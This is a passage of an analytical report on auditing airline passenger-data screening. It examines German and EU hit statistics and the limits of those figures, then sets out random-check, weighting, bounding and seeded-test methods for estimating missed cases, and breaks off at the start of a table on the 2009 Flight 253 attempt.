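The police made all 1,556 arrests on existing alerts for those people's arrest, using the passenger data to find out which flights to meet. This is useful police work, and confirming a passenger's identity gives fairly solid ground truth about whether a wanted person was on the plane. However, the arrests are not evidence that the system can pick out dangerous people whom nobody is looking for.

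The German government's August 2022 reply, *Umsetzung des Urteils des Europäischen Gerichtshofs zur Anwendung der Flugpassagierdaten-Richtlinie in Deutschland*, describes how patterns for screening passengers are made. An agency such as customs sends the passenger information unit a written request based on how known offenders operate. The request lists features that raise suspicion and features that lower it. The unit turns these into a pattern, sometimes using stored passenger data to narrow it so that as few people as possible match.

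The Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) lists 83 patterns that the unit had active in October 2025, of which 53 came from the Federal Police, 27 from customs and three from the BKA. Pattern matches made up under 2 per cent of all cases in 2025, and the government gives no separate outcome for them. The table of measures could hardly include one, because it counts only travellers who turned out to be the person in an alert. If a pattern flagged a passenger nobody had been looking for and officers found heroin on her, the table would leave her out. It would also leave out passengers whom officers searched because of a pattern and then let go.

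The agencies probably have some of this information. German law requires a review of each pattern at least every six months, according to the Bundesregierung's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union*. The oldest pattern still active in October 2025 had been running since December 2021, so it should have passed at least seven reviews. An auditor should ask for the records of those reviews, and for how many people officers met, searched and cleared under each pattern.

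Even full disclosure might reveal little about whether a single pattern works. If 83 patterns were active throughout 2025, each produced about 56 cases on average. A pattern that led to one seizure in 56 cases could be useful but have found fewer than usual that year, or it could be useless and have found one by chance. Pooling results from patterns with the same purpose would help, though it could hide a bad pattern among good ones.

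The number of active patterns rose from 56 in May 2024 to 83 in October 2025, while pattern cases fell from 6,831 in 2024 to 4,615 in 2025. The unit may have made its patterns narrower, which would spare some innocent travellers but could also let more smugglers through. Without the outcomes of these cases, nobody outside the unit can tell whether precision went up.

### Why the match rate seemed to double

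The Left Party's questions hardly change from year to year, which makes the replies look easy to compare.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers counted (millions) | 30.9 | 62.7 | 125.7 | 153.7 | 176.9 |
| Unit for matches | Technical matches | Technical matches | Technical matches | Cases | Cases |
| From databases | 235,889 | 304,135 | 377,363 | 207,409 | 242,427 |
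| From patterns | 1,811 | 5,561 | 6,415 | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 24,561 | 46,958 | 68,856 | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Passed on, as a share of matches | 10.3% | 15.2% | 17.9% | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Measures on people | 3,593 | 8,844 | 9,800 | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests | 460 | 1,052 | 1,484 | 1,525 | 1,556 |

The share that reviewers passed on rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 42 per cent in 2024, but the government had changed what it counted, so the rise does not show that accuracy doubled. Up to 2023 it reported technical matches, and one passenger on one flight can trigger several of them. From 2024 it reported cases, which bundle those matches together. The number passed on was always counted in cases, so the older percentages are cases divided by matches, which makes them too low.

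A rough calculation suggests the change of unit could explain the whole jump. In 2024, database matching produced 1.35 cases for every 1,000 passengers. At that rate, it would have produced about 170,000 cases in 2023, and the 68,856 passed on would have been 41 per cent of them. The true rate for 2023 may have been different, but there is no good reason to believe matching became twice as accurate.

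Press reports said that 98 per cent of matches in 2019 had turned out to be false, and blamed similar names and missing dates of birth. That figure is probably not comparable with the 59 per cent that reviewers did not pass on in 2025. It apparently covers only matches against databases, because a 2019 reply published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, describes pattern matching as a function still to come. It is also probably based on single matches, like the figures in the replies for 2020 to 2023. Some of the apparent improvement may be real, since the share passed on rose from 10 to 18 per cent between 2020 and 2023, before the unit of counting changed.

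Since February 2023 reviewers have also had to apply a stricter legal test, which requires the suspected crime to have an objective link to air travel. They may now drop a match that fails this test even if it names the right person. The share of air passengers whose data Germany processed has also changed, from 86 per cent in mid-2022 to 72 per cent at the end of 2023 and about 90 per cent by August 2025.

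The figures for 2024 and 2025 use the same units, so they are easier to compare. Passengers rose by 15 per cent, measures by 23 per cent and arrests by only 2 per cent. Targeted open checks made up 1,500 of the 2,393 additional measures. Perhaps the system got better at finding people marked for these checks, but the police may just have issued more alerts asking for them. An auditor would need the number of active alerts of each kind to find out.

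### The European Commission's 2020 review

The EU directive on passenger data required the European Commission to report by May 2020 on whether collecting the data was necessary and proportionate. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) gives figures for the EU as a whole. In 2019, automatic processing picked out 0.59 per cent of passengers, and after review the national units passed on data about 0.11 per cent to other authorities. The rates for 2018 were 0.25 and 0.04 per cent.

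Such small shares do not support the conclusion the Commission drew from them, that the systems were "working in line with the objective of identifying high risk passengers". Picking 0.59 per cent of passengers at random, then keeping about a fifth of them at random, would produce the same percentages. Small shares do show that the authorities leave most travellers alone, which matters for privacy, but they do not show whether the authorities picked the right ones.

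The same rates imply that reviewers did not pass on 84 per cent of the travellers picked out in 2018 and 81 per cent in 2019. The EU Court of Justice cited a similar figure in its 2022 judgment on the directive. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports it as five out of six individuals "falsely identified". EDRi argues that this should be enough to show the automated analysis is unsuitable for preventing terrorism.

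The five-out-of-six figure is a share of flagged travellers. The false-positive rate is a share of all harmless travellers screened, a far larger group, and was only about 0.48 per cent in 2019 if every match that reviewers dropped was wrong. Both figures describe the same system, but campaigners will probably quote the first and ministries the second.

The figure is best read as the share of matches that reviewers did not confirm, so "falsely identified" is also too strong. One member state told the Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because it lacked the details to confirm who the passenger was. Some of those passengers may have been the people in the database. A transmitted match may also still be wrong, because the officer at the gate has not yet looked at the passport.

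In any case, EDRi's conclusion also depends on how much each wrong match harms the traveller. A match that a clerk clears in a few minutes takes away some of her privacy, but one that ends in a search does much more harm. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, observes that the Court treated false positives as a possible obstacle to proportionality without saying how many would be too many.

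### What the case studies can prove

In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2020)305* (2020), the European Commission admitted that the national statistics were "not fully standardised" and could not support hard quantitative analysis. It added that investigators often cannot separate the contribution of passenger data from that of other evidence. The Commission therefore relied heavily on examples from national authorities.

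Some published cases are impressive because they show that targeting rules can find people who are on no list, something the German figures never show. In one case, officers arrested a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin, whose booking fitted criteria that the authorities had built after arresting other smugglers. In another, the criteria pointed to someone who might be travelling to a terrorist training camp, and the authorities later confirmed that the person was involved in a violent extremist organisation.

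These figures all count hits, however, and omit the total number of travellers flagged. The Commission does not say how many other passengers fitted the heroin criteria but carried nothing illegal. If there were nine, the rule is excellent, but if there were 9,000, officers might have done about as well by picking passengers at random from the same flights.

Other examples do not involve a flag. Two people arrested for drug dealing denied knowing each other until a search of stored bookings after their arrest showed that they had travelled together 20 times in two years. The German unit supplied data in response to 4,580 requests for such searches in 2025. These searches may be a good reason to keep some data, but they cannot justify scoring or flagging passengers before they land.

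In a letter to three commissioners, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, objected that the Commission had offered only thirteen case studies and had not released their detailed circumstances. The Board said the review had not shown that the system was necessary or proportionate, and had raised even more doubts.

The board's best point concerned a fugitive with a six-year sentence for drug offences, whom police arrested as he landed from outside the EU. Border guards would have found him anyway when they checked the Schengen Information System, the shared European database of wanted people and objects. The board said passenger data had "merely led to a time advantage". The Commission had already argued that early warning is often crucial, because the data arrive one or two days before departure and give the police time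 to prepare. That is plausible for a violent suspect, but the benefit is then a safer or more reliable arrest, and the Commission should have counted how often the extra day made a difference.

The board's own estimates also deserve some suspicion. It applied the 2019 rates to 924 million air passengers from 2018 and estimated that computers had picked out about 5.5 million "persons" and that data on about a million went to the authorities. It conceded that its total might include flights without data collection. It did not mention that air traffic statistics count the same traveller again on each trip, so the number of separate people must be lower.

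According to Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, the European Commission assessed the directive positively overall and saw no current need to amend it. The Commission still refers to "tangible results" on its website and is now carrying out another evaluation. That evaluation would be much more useful than the last one if it separated database matches from matches to pre-determined criteria and reported the searches that found nothing.

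### A checklist for published figures

An auditor, or a journalist with a calculator, can put these questions to any hit figure.

1. What unit does it count? In 2025 airlines sent Germany about 3.5 records for every passenger counted. heise online's *BKA* divided the 1,525 arrests of 2024 by 548 million records and called the success rate very low. The Left Party made a worse slip in the preamble to its 2024 questions. It put the wanted people whom officers met in 2022 at 0.005 per cent of all passengers, but it had divided by records. The true share must have been several times higher.

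2. Which stage of review had the cases reached? The Federal Police run a separate system that checks passport data on selected routes, and it produced 20,161 hits on people in 2025. That looks better than the 12,819 measures from booking data, but the government does not say whether officers had confirmed those 20,161 hits or met the passengers.

3. Do the outcomes fit the stated purpose? Germany adopted its system to fight terrorism and serious crime. Of the 8,844 alerts that officers acted on in 2021, 7,804 fell under the legal heading for serious crime and 1,040 under the terrorism headings. More than half of all the alerts asked only where someone was, and the person concerned can be a witness.

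4. Can the same person appear more than once? *EU PNR Directive Germany stored and processed 63 million passengers* (2022) describes the total for 2021 as "corrected for double counting". The government had removed repeated records, but its own note warns that frequent flyers may still appear several times.

5. Which outcomes are missing? A reply published by the Austrian Parliament explains that Austria's passenger unit does not generally process the results of the investigations that follow its referrals. Successes are therefore not evident, unless one counts the matches themselves as successes. An auditor can calculate the result twice, once as if all the unknown outcomes were correct flags and once as if none were.

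6. What would officers have found anyway? A wanted man who flies in from outside the Schengen area has to show his passport, and many of the same flights also go through the Federal Police's passport-data system. The government does not publish the overlap. Passenger data should add most on flights within the Schengen area, where travellers normally skip passport control, so arrests on those flights are the best available evidence of added value. Germany reported 616 arrests on flights within the EU for 2023 and exactly 616 again for 2024, a coincidence that somebody should check. Asked about 2025, the government gave 982 arrests on entry and replied that it keeps no statistics on how many involved flights from other EU countries.

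## Using random checks to estimate what is missed

The published figures cover only travellers whom officers had some reason to stop. To estimate how many offenders got through, officers must also search a random sample of the travellers whom nothing flagged.

### Why searched travellers are a misleading sample

Because of the selective labels problem, an auditor who tests a model on searched travellers learns only its error rate among them. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) show formally in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that the error rate in the whole population may be quite different, and that collecting more records of the same kind will not help.

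This problem has an older name in medicine, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on diagnostic tests. Suppose 200 patients have a disease and a scan detects 100 of them. Doctors then biopsy 90 per cent of the patients with a positive scan and 10 per cent of those with a negative one. The biopsies confirm 90 cases in the first group and 10 in the second, so the scan appears to catch 90 per cent of cases when it catches only half. A statistician can correct this by counting each biopsied patient with a negative scan ten times and each one with a positive scan slightly more than once. But the correction works only if the doctors ignored every other sign of illness when choosing whom to biopsy, and good doctors would take those signs into account.

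Schubert and colleagues trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. They scored each model by how often it ranked a patient with the outcome above a patient without it, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The models scored 74 to 77 per cent among tested patients but did worse than guessing among untested ones, scoring 38 to 48 per cent.

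The likely reason is that patients with a normal-looking ECG mostly got the test when something else had worried the doctor. Normal-looking ECGs in the training data therefore often came from patients with the disease, and the models learned to treat them as a sign of it. The comparison is imperfect because untested patients had no test result, so the researchers used serious heart problems and deaths within 30 days instead. But models trained on forms of the disease that do show up on an ECG still scored 68 to 71 per cent, so the change of outcome is probably not the whole explanation.

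The same thing could happen with travellers. If officers search a passenger with an unremarkable booking only when they notice her sweating, the records will link unremarkable bookings with drugs. A model that sees only the bookings will then rank thousands of ordinary passengers too high.

### A worked example

A random check avoids the problem because the officer's suspicions don't affect who is chosen. Suppose 1,000,000 people cross a border and the system flags 10,000 of them. Officers search everyone flagged and find 500 violations. They also search 5,000 of the other 990,000 people, chosen at random, and find 10 violations.

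Ten in 5,000 is 0.2 per cent. If the same share holds for all 990,000 unflagged travellers, about 1,980 of them had a violation.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** (all searched) | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| **Not flagged** (estimated from random checks) | About 1,980 | About 988,020 | 990,000 |
| **All travellers** | About 2,480 | About 997,520 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity is 500 ÷ 2,480, or about 20 per cent, so the system missed about four violations for every one it caught. The auditor can also estimate the base rate (0.25 per cent) and the false-positive rate (0.95 per cent).

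The estimate is rough because it rests on only ten finds. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the violation rate among unflagged travellers is about 0.10 to 0.37 per cent, which corresponds to 950 to 3,640 missed violations. Sensitivity could therefore be from about 12 to 35 per cent. Four times as many checks, finding 40 violations, would narrow the range for sensitivity to about 16 to 26 per cent.

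Flagged travellers in this example are 25 times as likely as unflagged ones to have a violation, and the system still misses most violations. The two facts fit together through a simple formula:

sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity) = (violation rate among flagged ÷ violation rate among unflagged) × (number flagged ÷ number unflagged).

Here that is 25 × (10,000 ÷ 990,000), or about 0.25, which again gives a sensitivity of 20 per cent. An agency that advertises how much better its targeting is than chance has given only one of the two terms on the right. If it flags one traveller in a hundred, most violations can still be among the other 99, even when the targeting is very good.

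If the agency stored a score for every traveller, the auditor can also use the random sample to estimate how many violations a lower cutoff would have caught, by looking up the scores of the ten violators. The auditor can test another model on the same travellers. Because earlier targeting did not select these people, their records are also useful for retraining a model without repeating its past targeting patterns.

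### When the searches themselves miss things

The example assumes, unrealistically, that officers find every violation when they search someone. The sensitivity estimate is still correct if officers miss the same share of violations in both groups. Suppose they find only half in each. There were then really 1,000 violations among flagged travellers and 3,960 among the others, and sensitivity is 1,000 ÷ 4,960, still 20 per cent. However, the number of missed violations and the precision of the flags are both twice what the auditor measured.

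The audit will overstate sensitivity if officers search flagged people more thoroughly than randomly chosen ones. An officer who knows that a traveller was picked at random may well give her bag only a quick look. If officers find everything on flagged travellers but only half of what the randomly chosen ones carry, the true figures are 500 and 3,960. Real sensitivity is then 11 per cent, and the audit's estimate is nearly double that. The remedy, which the SPOT study also needed, is to keep the person doing the search from knowing why the traveller was selected.

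Officers may miss a larger share of threats among unflagged travellers even when they search everyone the same way, because a smuggler who knows how to avoid a flag probably also knows how to hide a package. This too makes the system look better than it is, and blinding officers to the flags would not fix it.

### COMPEX, the US random examinations

The US Customs Service began making such estimates in 1995 with its Compliance Measurement Examination programme, COMPEX. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) reports that the programme was fully running by fiscal year 1997, at 20 airports and about 70 land crossings. Officers at each port with more than a million passengers a year examined about 12,000 randomly chosen people annually, or 33 a day.

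For fiscal year 2000, Customs estimated that it had caught 20.4 per cent of serious violations at airports and 15.3 per cent at land crossings. It also estimated that targeted inspections were 15.6 times as effective as random ones at airports and 12.6 times as effective at land crossings. If "effective" means violations found per inspection, the formula above implies that Customs targeted only about 1.5 per cent of travellers, which would explain how its officers could do much better than chance and still miss about four-fifths of serious violations.

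These estimates may have made inspections look more effective than they were. GAO staff visited Los Angeles airport and the San Ysidro crossing near San Diego, and saw inspectors depart from the rules at both. One inspector in Los Angeles, who was monitoring two lines of passengers, said he always picked from the same one. At San Ysidro, inspectors looked briefly over a vehicle and apparently skipped the mandatory interview and computer checks. Hasty random inspections miss violations, which makes the share caught look too high. COMPEX also left out pedestrians and bus passengers at San Ysidro, about a third of the international travellers there, and nobody can tell whether this raised or lowered the estimates. GAO concluded that the statistics might not be reliable, though it cautioned that the two ports might not represent the country.

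The immigration service's programme, INTEX, was smaller and worse. It checked only five travellers a day at large ports and one at small ones. No port completed all its scheduled inspections, and in fiscal year 1999 San Juan airport completed only 45 per cent. The service still produced estimates, including one that it had stopped 42.4 per cent of inadmissible foreigners at the airports in the pilot. It later ended the programme.

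CBP inherited COMPEX and improved the selection. According to GAO's *Land Ports of Entry*, a 2019 audit, a computer drew a random sample of private vehicles that officers had already cleared to enter, and officers then examined them thoroughly. Sampling after clearance is a good design because any violation the second examination finds is one the normal inspection missed. CBP multiplied the violation rate in the sample by the number of travellers whom officers had not sent to secondary inspection, then added the violations found by normal inspection. It divided the violations found by normal inspection by this total to get the "interception rate", which is the sensitivity of the whole inspection.

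CBP kept that rate for internal use, and GAO left it out of the public audit because it was deemed sensitive. GAO did disclose that CBP's target was below the rate it was already achieving. CBP instead published the estimated share of private vehicles whose occupants obeyed the law, which was above 99 per cent every year from 2015 to 2018. This share mostly measures how honest travellers are, and it would be nearly as high if officers caught nobody.

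DHS told Congress in its border metrics report for 2017 that it had no way to estimate undetected major infractions, although CBP was already using COMPEX to do so. CBP officials said miscommunication was probably the cause, and DHS included an estimate the following year.

DHS acknowledges the programme's remaining weaknesses in its metrics report for fiscal year 2023. The estimates assume that examinations find every infraction. The estimated number of undetected infractions depends on this assumption, but the interception rate requires only that searches be equally good, as explained above. Selection is also less random at airports, which lack the automated systems that pick vehicles at land crossings.

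Another problem, which DHS does not discuss, is that the definition of a major infraction includes hits in the terrorist watchlist and a national crime database. The ordinary computer check should find nearly all of these hits, and an examiner who repeats the check will seldom find one it missed. Counting them is likely to raise any detection rate, even if officers often miss hidden drugs.

COMPEX also could not show an auditor how well a risk score worked on its own, because it measured lists, rules, scores and officers' hunches together. To separate them, CBP would have to record why officers sent each traveller to secondary inspection. According to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), DHS officials said they lacked suitable data on those reasons.

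CBP suspended COMPEX at land crossings and cut it back at airports in March 2020, when the pandemic reduced travel. The programme was still suspended in February 2024 while CBP reviewed its methods, and officials have since told GAO that it will not operate in fiscal year 2026 and that they do not know when it will resume. The U.S. Code still requires DHS to report on major infractions and unlawful entries at ports of entry, and calls for randomised secondary screening as a source of data. DHS says that the samples contained too few positive findings to estimate unlawful entries, and that it cannot take larger samples without slowing legitimate trade and travel.

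That constraint is real, but it does not explain stopping the random checks altogether, because a sample too small to estimate unlawful entries can still be large enough to estimate undeclared goods. With COMPEX suspended, CBP has no current estimate of either.

### Checking some travellers more often than others

A simple lottery mostly selects people who are very unlikely to have done anything wrong. An auditor can learn more from the same number of checks by giving riskier travellers a higher chance of selection and correcting for this with inverse-probability weighting. This method counts each checked person as many times as needed to stand for similar people whom officers did not check.

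Suppose that 90,000 of the 990,000 unflagged travellers in the earlier example scored just below the cutoff. Officers check 2,000 of these and 3,000 of the other 900,000, and find 36 violations in the first group and one in the second. Each person checked represents 45 travellers in the first group and 300 in the second, so the estimate is 36 × 45 + 1 × 300, or 1,920 missed violations. Ignoring these weights and applying the combined rate of 37 in 5,000 to all 990,000 travellers would give an estimate of more than 7,300.

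If the true violation rates in the two groups are 1.8 and 0.04 per cent, the typical error of this estimate is about 425 violations, compared with 626 for a simple lottery of the same size. However, a single violation found in the low-risk group adds 300 to the estimated total.

Everyone must have some chance of selection. If officers never check a group, such as the pedestrians at San Ysidro, weighting cannot correct for the gap because there are no results from that group to weight. Park and Lee (2026), in *Surrogate-assisted optimal sampling for risk prediction under measurement constraints*, build a minimum chance of selection into their method for this reason. They start with known positive cases and a limited budget for checking the rest. After a small pilot sample with equal chances of selection, they raise the chance for people whose outcomes would most improve the model's predictions.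 The method requires the known cases to be truly positive. Drug seizures should meet that condition, but watchlist entries would not.

The best-known result on unequal checking is about catching offenders quickly, not counting them. In 2009 William Press asked how a screener should spread repeated checks over a population that contains one offender. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, derive his answer again with the assumptions spelled out:

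- Exactly one person is the offender, and the screener knows each person's probability *p* of being that person.
- The screener picks people at random for each check, with a chance *q* that can differ between people, and does not remember whom it has already cleared.
- A check always recognises the offender.

Suppose each person has probability *p* of being the offender and probability *q* of being picked at each check. If a particular person is the offender, it takes 1/*q* checks on average to pick them, so the overall average is the sum of *p*/*q* over everyone. This sum is smallest when *q* is proportional to the square root of *p*, so someone who is 100 times as likely to be the offender should be checked only ten times as often.

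In a group of 1,000 people where ten are each 100 times as risky as any of the others, checking people in proportion to the square root of their risk finds the offender after 597 checks on average. Checking people at random without regard to risk takes 1,000 on average. Checking them in direct proportion to their risk also takes 1,000, because the screener keeps rechecking the same ten people and takes very many checks to find an offender who is not one of them.

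The answer changes with the assumptions. If the screener can check people in order of risk, starting with the riskiest, and never repeat a check, the average in this example falls to 254. Hoogstrate and Klaassen call such schemes "authoritarian", since people would have to accept being put in order. If checks sometimes fail, *q* should be proportional to the square root of the ratio of *p* to the chance that a check succeeds, so people whose contraband is harder to find should be checked more often.

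A cap on the number of checks matters more. Xiao-Li Meng objected in 2012 that an offender may then get through undetected, so minimising the average time to find one makes little sense. The screener should instead minimise the chance of escape. If each traveller passes only once and the probabilities are exactly right, that means using every available check on the riskiest people. Real borders are closer to this case than to Press's, since passengers leave the airport whether or not officers have checked them. But a rule that never checks people with low scores gives offenders a safe route once they learn how the scoring works, and leaves the agency unable to tell whether the scores are right.

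An auditor can still use Press's square-root rule to make a weighted estimate of rare violations as precise as possible, because the estimate's uncertainty also depends on the sum of *p*/*q*. The split between the two groups above follows this rule, since people just below the cutoff were 45 times as likely to have a violation and about seven times (√45) as likely to be checked. In practice the auditor has to guess the risks beforehand. A bad guess widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the result, as long as the weights are correct.

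### The cost of searching people at random

In the worked example, officers searched 4,990 people who had done nothing and whom nobody suspected. If they had used all 5,000 checks on travellers just below the cutoff, where the violation rate was 1.8 per cent, they would have found about 90 violations instead of ten. Checking at random therefore meant missing about 80 violations that officers could have caught. That seems reasonable occasionally, to discover that the system misses four-fifths of its targets, but it is harder to justify every month if the estimate barely changes.

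US officers may inspect every person who comes through a port of entry, as GAO noted in its 2001 report. However, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Montoya de Hernandez* (1985) that officers need reasonable suspicion to hold a traveller beyond a routine search because they think she has swallowed drugs. Random selection doesn't give them reasonable suspicion, so a random check has to stop at a point where a search of a suspect could continue. The audit will therefore tend to undercount swallowed drugs among unflagged travellers. It is better to leave such offences out of the results for both flagged and unflagged travellers, because the two groups can't be searched equally thoroughly for them.

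A lottery has an advantage for the travellers it picks, because officers can honestly tell them that they were chosen by chance, provided a computer makes the choice. When officers pick "at random" by eye, their usual suspicions can influence the choice, and some travellers will be searched repeatedly in checks that are described as random. Sampling travellers at unequal rates based on a risk score also needs particular care. GAO's *Traveler Inspections* (2023) cites a 2014 CBP memorandum that bars officers from considering race or ethnicity in screening in all but the most exceptional circumstances. Such sampling could still take race or ethnicity into account indirectly if the score uses something closely related, such as travel to a particular country.

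If every crossing has the same chance of a random search, frequent travellers are searched more often. In the worked example, a commuter who crosses the border 500 times a year would face about two and a half random searches in that time, while most holidaymakers would never have one. Hoogstrate and Klaassen's model gives frequent travellers a lower chance on each trip, and an auditor can do the same and adjust the weights.

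### What a run of clean checks can show

The method works for violations that are reasonably common. When the checks find nothing, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate may be too low for the sample to detect. If a share *p* of unflagged travellers has the target condition, the chance that *n* random checks are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is about 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n*. So after *n* clean checks, an auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

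Five thousand clean checks would put the rate below 0.06 per cent, but there could still be nearly 600 violations among 990,000 people. Showing that fewer than one traveller in ten million is planning an attack would take 30 million clean checks. Twenty airports each doing 12,000 checks a year would need 125 years to complete them. To finish within a year, the United States would have to search about one in 11 of the 320 million travellers who came through its ports of entry in fiscal year 2022.

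Even a rate just under one in ten million would mean about 32 attackers among those 320 million travellers. The calculation also assumes that a search would expose an attacker.

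## Testing when random checks find nothing

When random checks find no cases, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on how common the target condition can be, but for terrorism that limit is too high to be much use. The auditor then has to make up for the missing data with an assumption, invented cases, past cases, or a comparison of several imperfect checks.

### How many misses the data allow

Suppose 1,000,000 people cross a border, the system flags 10,000 of them, and investigators confirm that 50 of those have the target condition. Nobody checks the other 990,000. The auditor cannot say how many cases the system missed, but can calculate the largest number consistent with a stated assumption.

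The rate among flagged travellers is 0.5 per cent. If unflagged travellers are no riskier than flagged ones, at most 0.5 per cent of them, or 4,950 people, have the condition. Sensitivity is then at least 1 per cent (50 of 5,000 cases), and could be as high as 100 per cent if the system missed nobody. The lower figure is no better than random selection, since flagging 1 per cent of travellers at random would also find about 1 per cent of the cases.

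Stronger assumptions raise the minimum:

| Assumed risk of an unflagged traveller | Most cases missed | Lowest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | 990,000 | 0.005% |
| No higher than a flagged traveller's | 4,950 | 1% |
| At most a tenth of it | 495 | 9% |
| At most a hundredth of it | About 50 | 50% |
| At most one 900th of it | About 5 | 90% |

If flagged travellers are at least *k* times as risky as the others, the minimum in this example is *k* ÷ (*k* + 99). This minimum does not depend on the number of confirmed cases, so confirming 500 instead of 50 would not change it. To raise it, the agency needs evidence about people it did not flag.

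A value of *k* measured for drugs with random checks may not apply to terrorists, because a system that is good at finding drugs may be bad at finding terrorists. Where a search would reveal the condition, random checks that find nothing put a firmer limit on the number of missed cases. The 5,000 clean checks in the earlier example were consistent with up to about 590 missed cases, so sensitivity here would be at least 8 per cent, without anyone having to trust the flags.

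### Bounds on a model's worst errors

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) develops a more refined calculation of this kind for models whose outcomes are known only for selected people. It compares checked and unchecked people who look alike in the records. The auditor chooses Γ (gamma), the largest factor by which the odds of the outcome may differ between the two groups. If half of the checked people had the outcome and Γ is 2, between a third and two-thirds of similar unchecked people had it.

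For each unchecked person, the auditor calculates the model's error if the person had the outcome and if they did not. Giving the larger of these two errors as much weight as Γ allows produces the highest possible error, and giving it as little as Γ allows produces the lowest. Mansouri applies this method to the average of the model's largest errors, such as the worst 5 per cent, and proves that every value between the two extremes is consistent with the records. In a simulation, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 records cut the average width of the reported range from 0.614 to 0.147, on a scale from 0 to 1. The part of the width due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

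The most useful addition for an auditor is a rule for choosing whom to check next. The rule prioritises people whose outcome is uncertain and would make a large difference to the measured error. Mansouri tested this on loans with known repayments by hiding about 55 per cent of the outcomes. Revealing 16 per cent of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61 per cent of the ambiguity when chosen with the rule, and 16 per cent when chosen at random. Choosing the loans with the least certain predictions removed none, because a prediction near 50 per cent is about equally wrong whether or not the loan is repaid.

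The method should suit fairly common violations, such as failing to declare goods, though nobody seems to have tried it at a border. It has several problems when applied to terrorism.

The auditor has to justify the choice of Γ with outside knowledge. In the loan test, the true Γ was 3, and the estimated ranges never contained the right answer when Mansouri set Γ below 2. A pilot of random checks can help, but if it finds no cases, it may not support any finite Γ.

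Like inverse-probability weighting, the calculation needs every type of person to have some chance of being checked. Mansouri's data on real loan applications did not meet this requirement, because it contained no issued loans for the 180,903 of 390,644 applicants with credit scores below 660. A border system that sends everyone above a cutoff to secondary inspection, and nobody else, likewise has no inspection results for travellers below the cutoff.

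De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest filling such gaps with the experts' judgments where the experts almost always agree. At a border, this would mean recording as harmless everyone whom officers reliably let through, including any threats they miss, which are what the audit is meant to count. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, instead assume that the recorded data explain who gets checked. This assumption is equivalent to setting Γ to 1, and it fails if officers react to something unrecorded that they see in the arrivals hall.

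If officers have checked some travellers of a certain type and none was an attacker, the formula gives exactly zero attackers among the unchecked ones, however large Γ is, because any multiple of zero is zero. Mansouri warns that this apparent certainty needs scrutiny.

An average of the worst errors can hide a few disastrous ones. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 travellers. If every mistake counts as 1, the average over the 5 per cent of travellers with the largest errors is 0.2. Missing ten attackers as well would raise it only to 0.2002.

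### Seeded and covert tests

In a seeded test, the auditor adds records of invented travellers who count as positive cases and sees how many the system flags. Someone outside the team that built the system should write these records. They should go in through the same channel as real bookings, without the reviewers' knowledge, and the auditor should delete them afterwards so that they do not end up in training data or get linked to a real person with the same name.

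If the system finds all 60 seeded cases, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 5 per cent on its miss rate for cases of that kind.

This calculation requires 60 different cases. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same booking every time, so 60 copies of one booking count as only one test. Changing only the passenger's name does not help if the rule ignores names.

The result also doesn't measure how well the system detects other kinds of case. If half of all real attackers resemble the seeded ones and the system misses everyone else, it could miss more than half of all attackers despite a perfect test. The auditor can't easily find out what share of real attackers resemble the seeded cases. Seeded cases and targeting rules often come from the same past cases, and then the test mainly confirms that the system recognises what its designers already had in mind.

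Seeded tests are probably most useful for watchlist matching. The ways a traveller's name can differ from its watchlist entry are fairly well understood, and include misspellings, swapped first and last names, and different transliterations from Arabic or Russian. An auditor can generate hundreds of variants of real entries and count how many the system matches. The method is much weaker for predictive scores, because an auditor can give an invented passenger a past attacker's booking details but not an intention to attack.

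A system that flags everyone would pass any seeded test, so the auditor should also report what share of ordinary travellers the system flags at the same settings.

Covert tests do something similar at a physical checkpoint, where authorised testers try to get prohibited items past the officers. An agency can publish the overall result without revealing what the testers carried or how they hid it. For example, if officers found the item in 28 of 40 attempts, the detection rate would be 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 53 to 83 per cent.

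This measures how well searches find violations, not how well travellers are chosen for searching, but an auditor can also use it to correct the results of random checks. If searches find only 70 per cent of violations, the estimate of 1,980 missed violations in the earlier worked example rises to about 2,830. The correction is fair only if the test items were about as hard to find as what smugglers carry. Testers who want to expose weaknesses will probably choose harder items, so a bad result may be a poor guide to how well searches work on an ordinary day.

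### Replaying the 2009 airliner attempt

In a replay, auditors take someone later found to have the condition the system looks for, restore the data as they stood before that discovery, and run the system again. On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam to Detroit. According to the White House (2010), the device ignited instead of exploding, and injured him and two other passengers. He was not on the terrorist watchlist, but the intelligence agencies knew about him.

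The dates below come from GAO's 2012 audit of the watchlist and from *Securing America’s Safety*, a DHS official's testimony to the Senate (Heyman, 2010).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June 2008 | The United States issues Abdulmutallab a visa |
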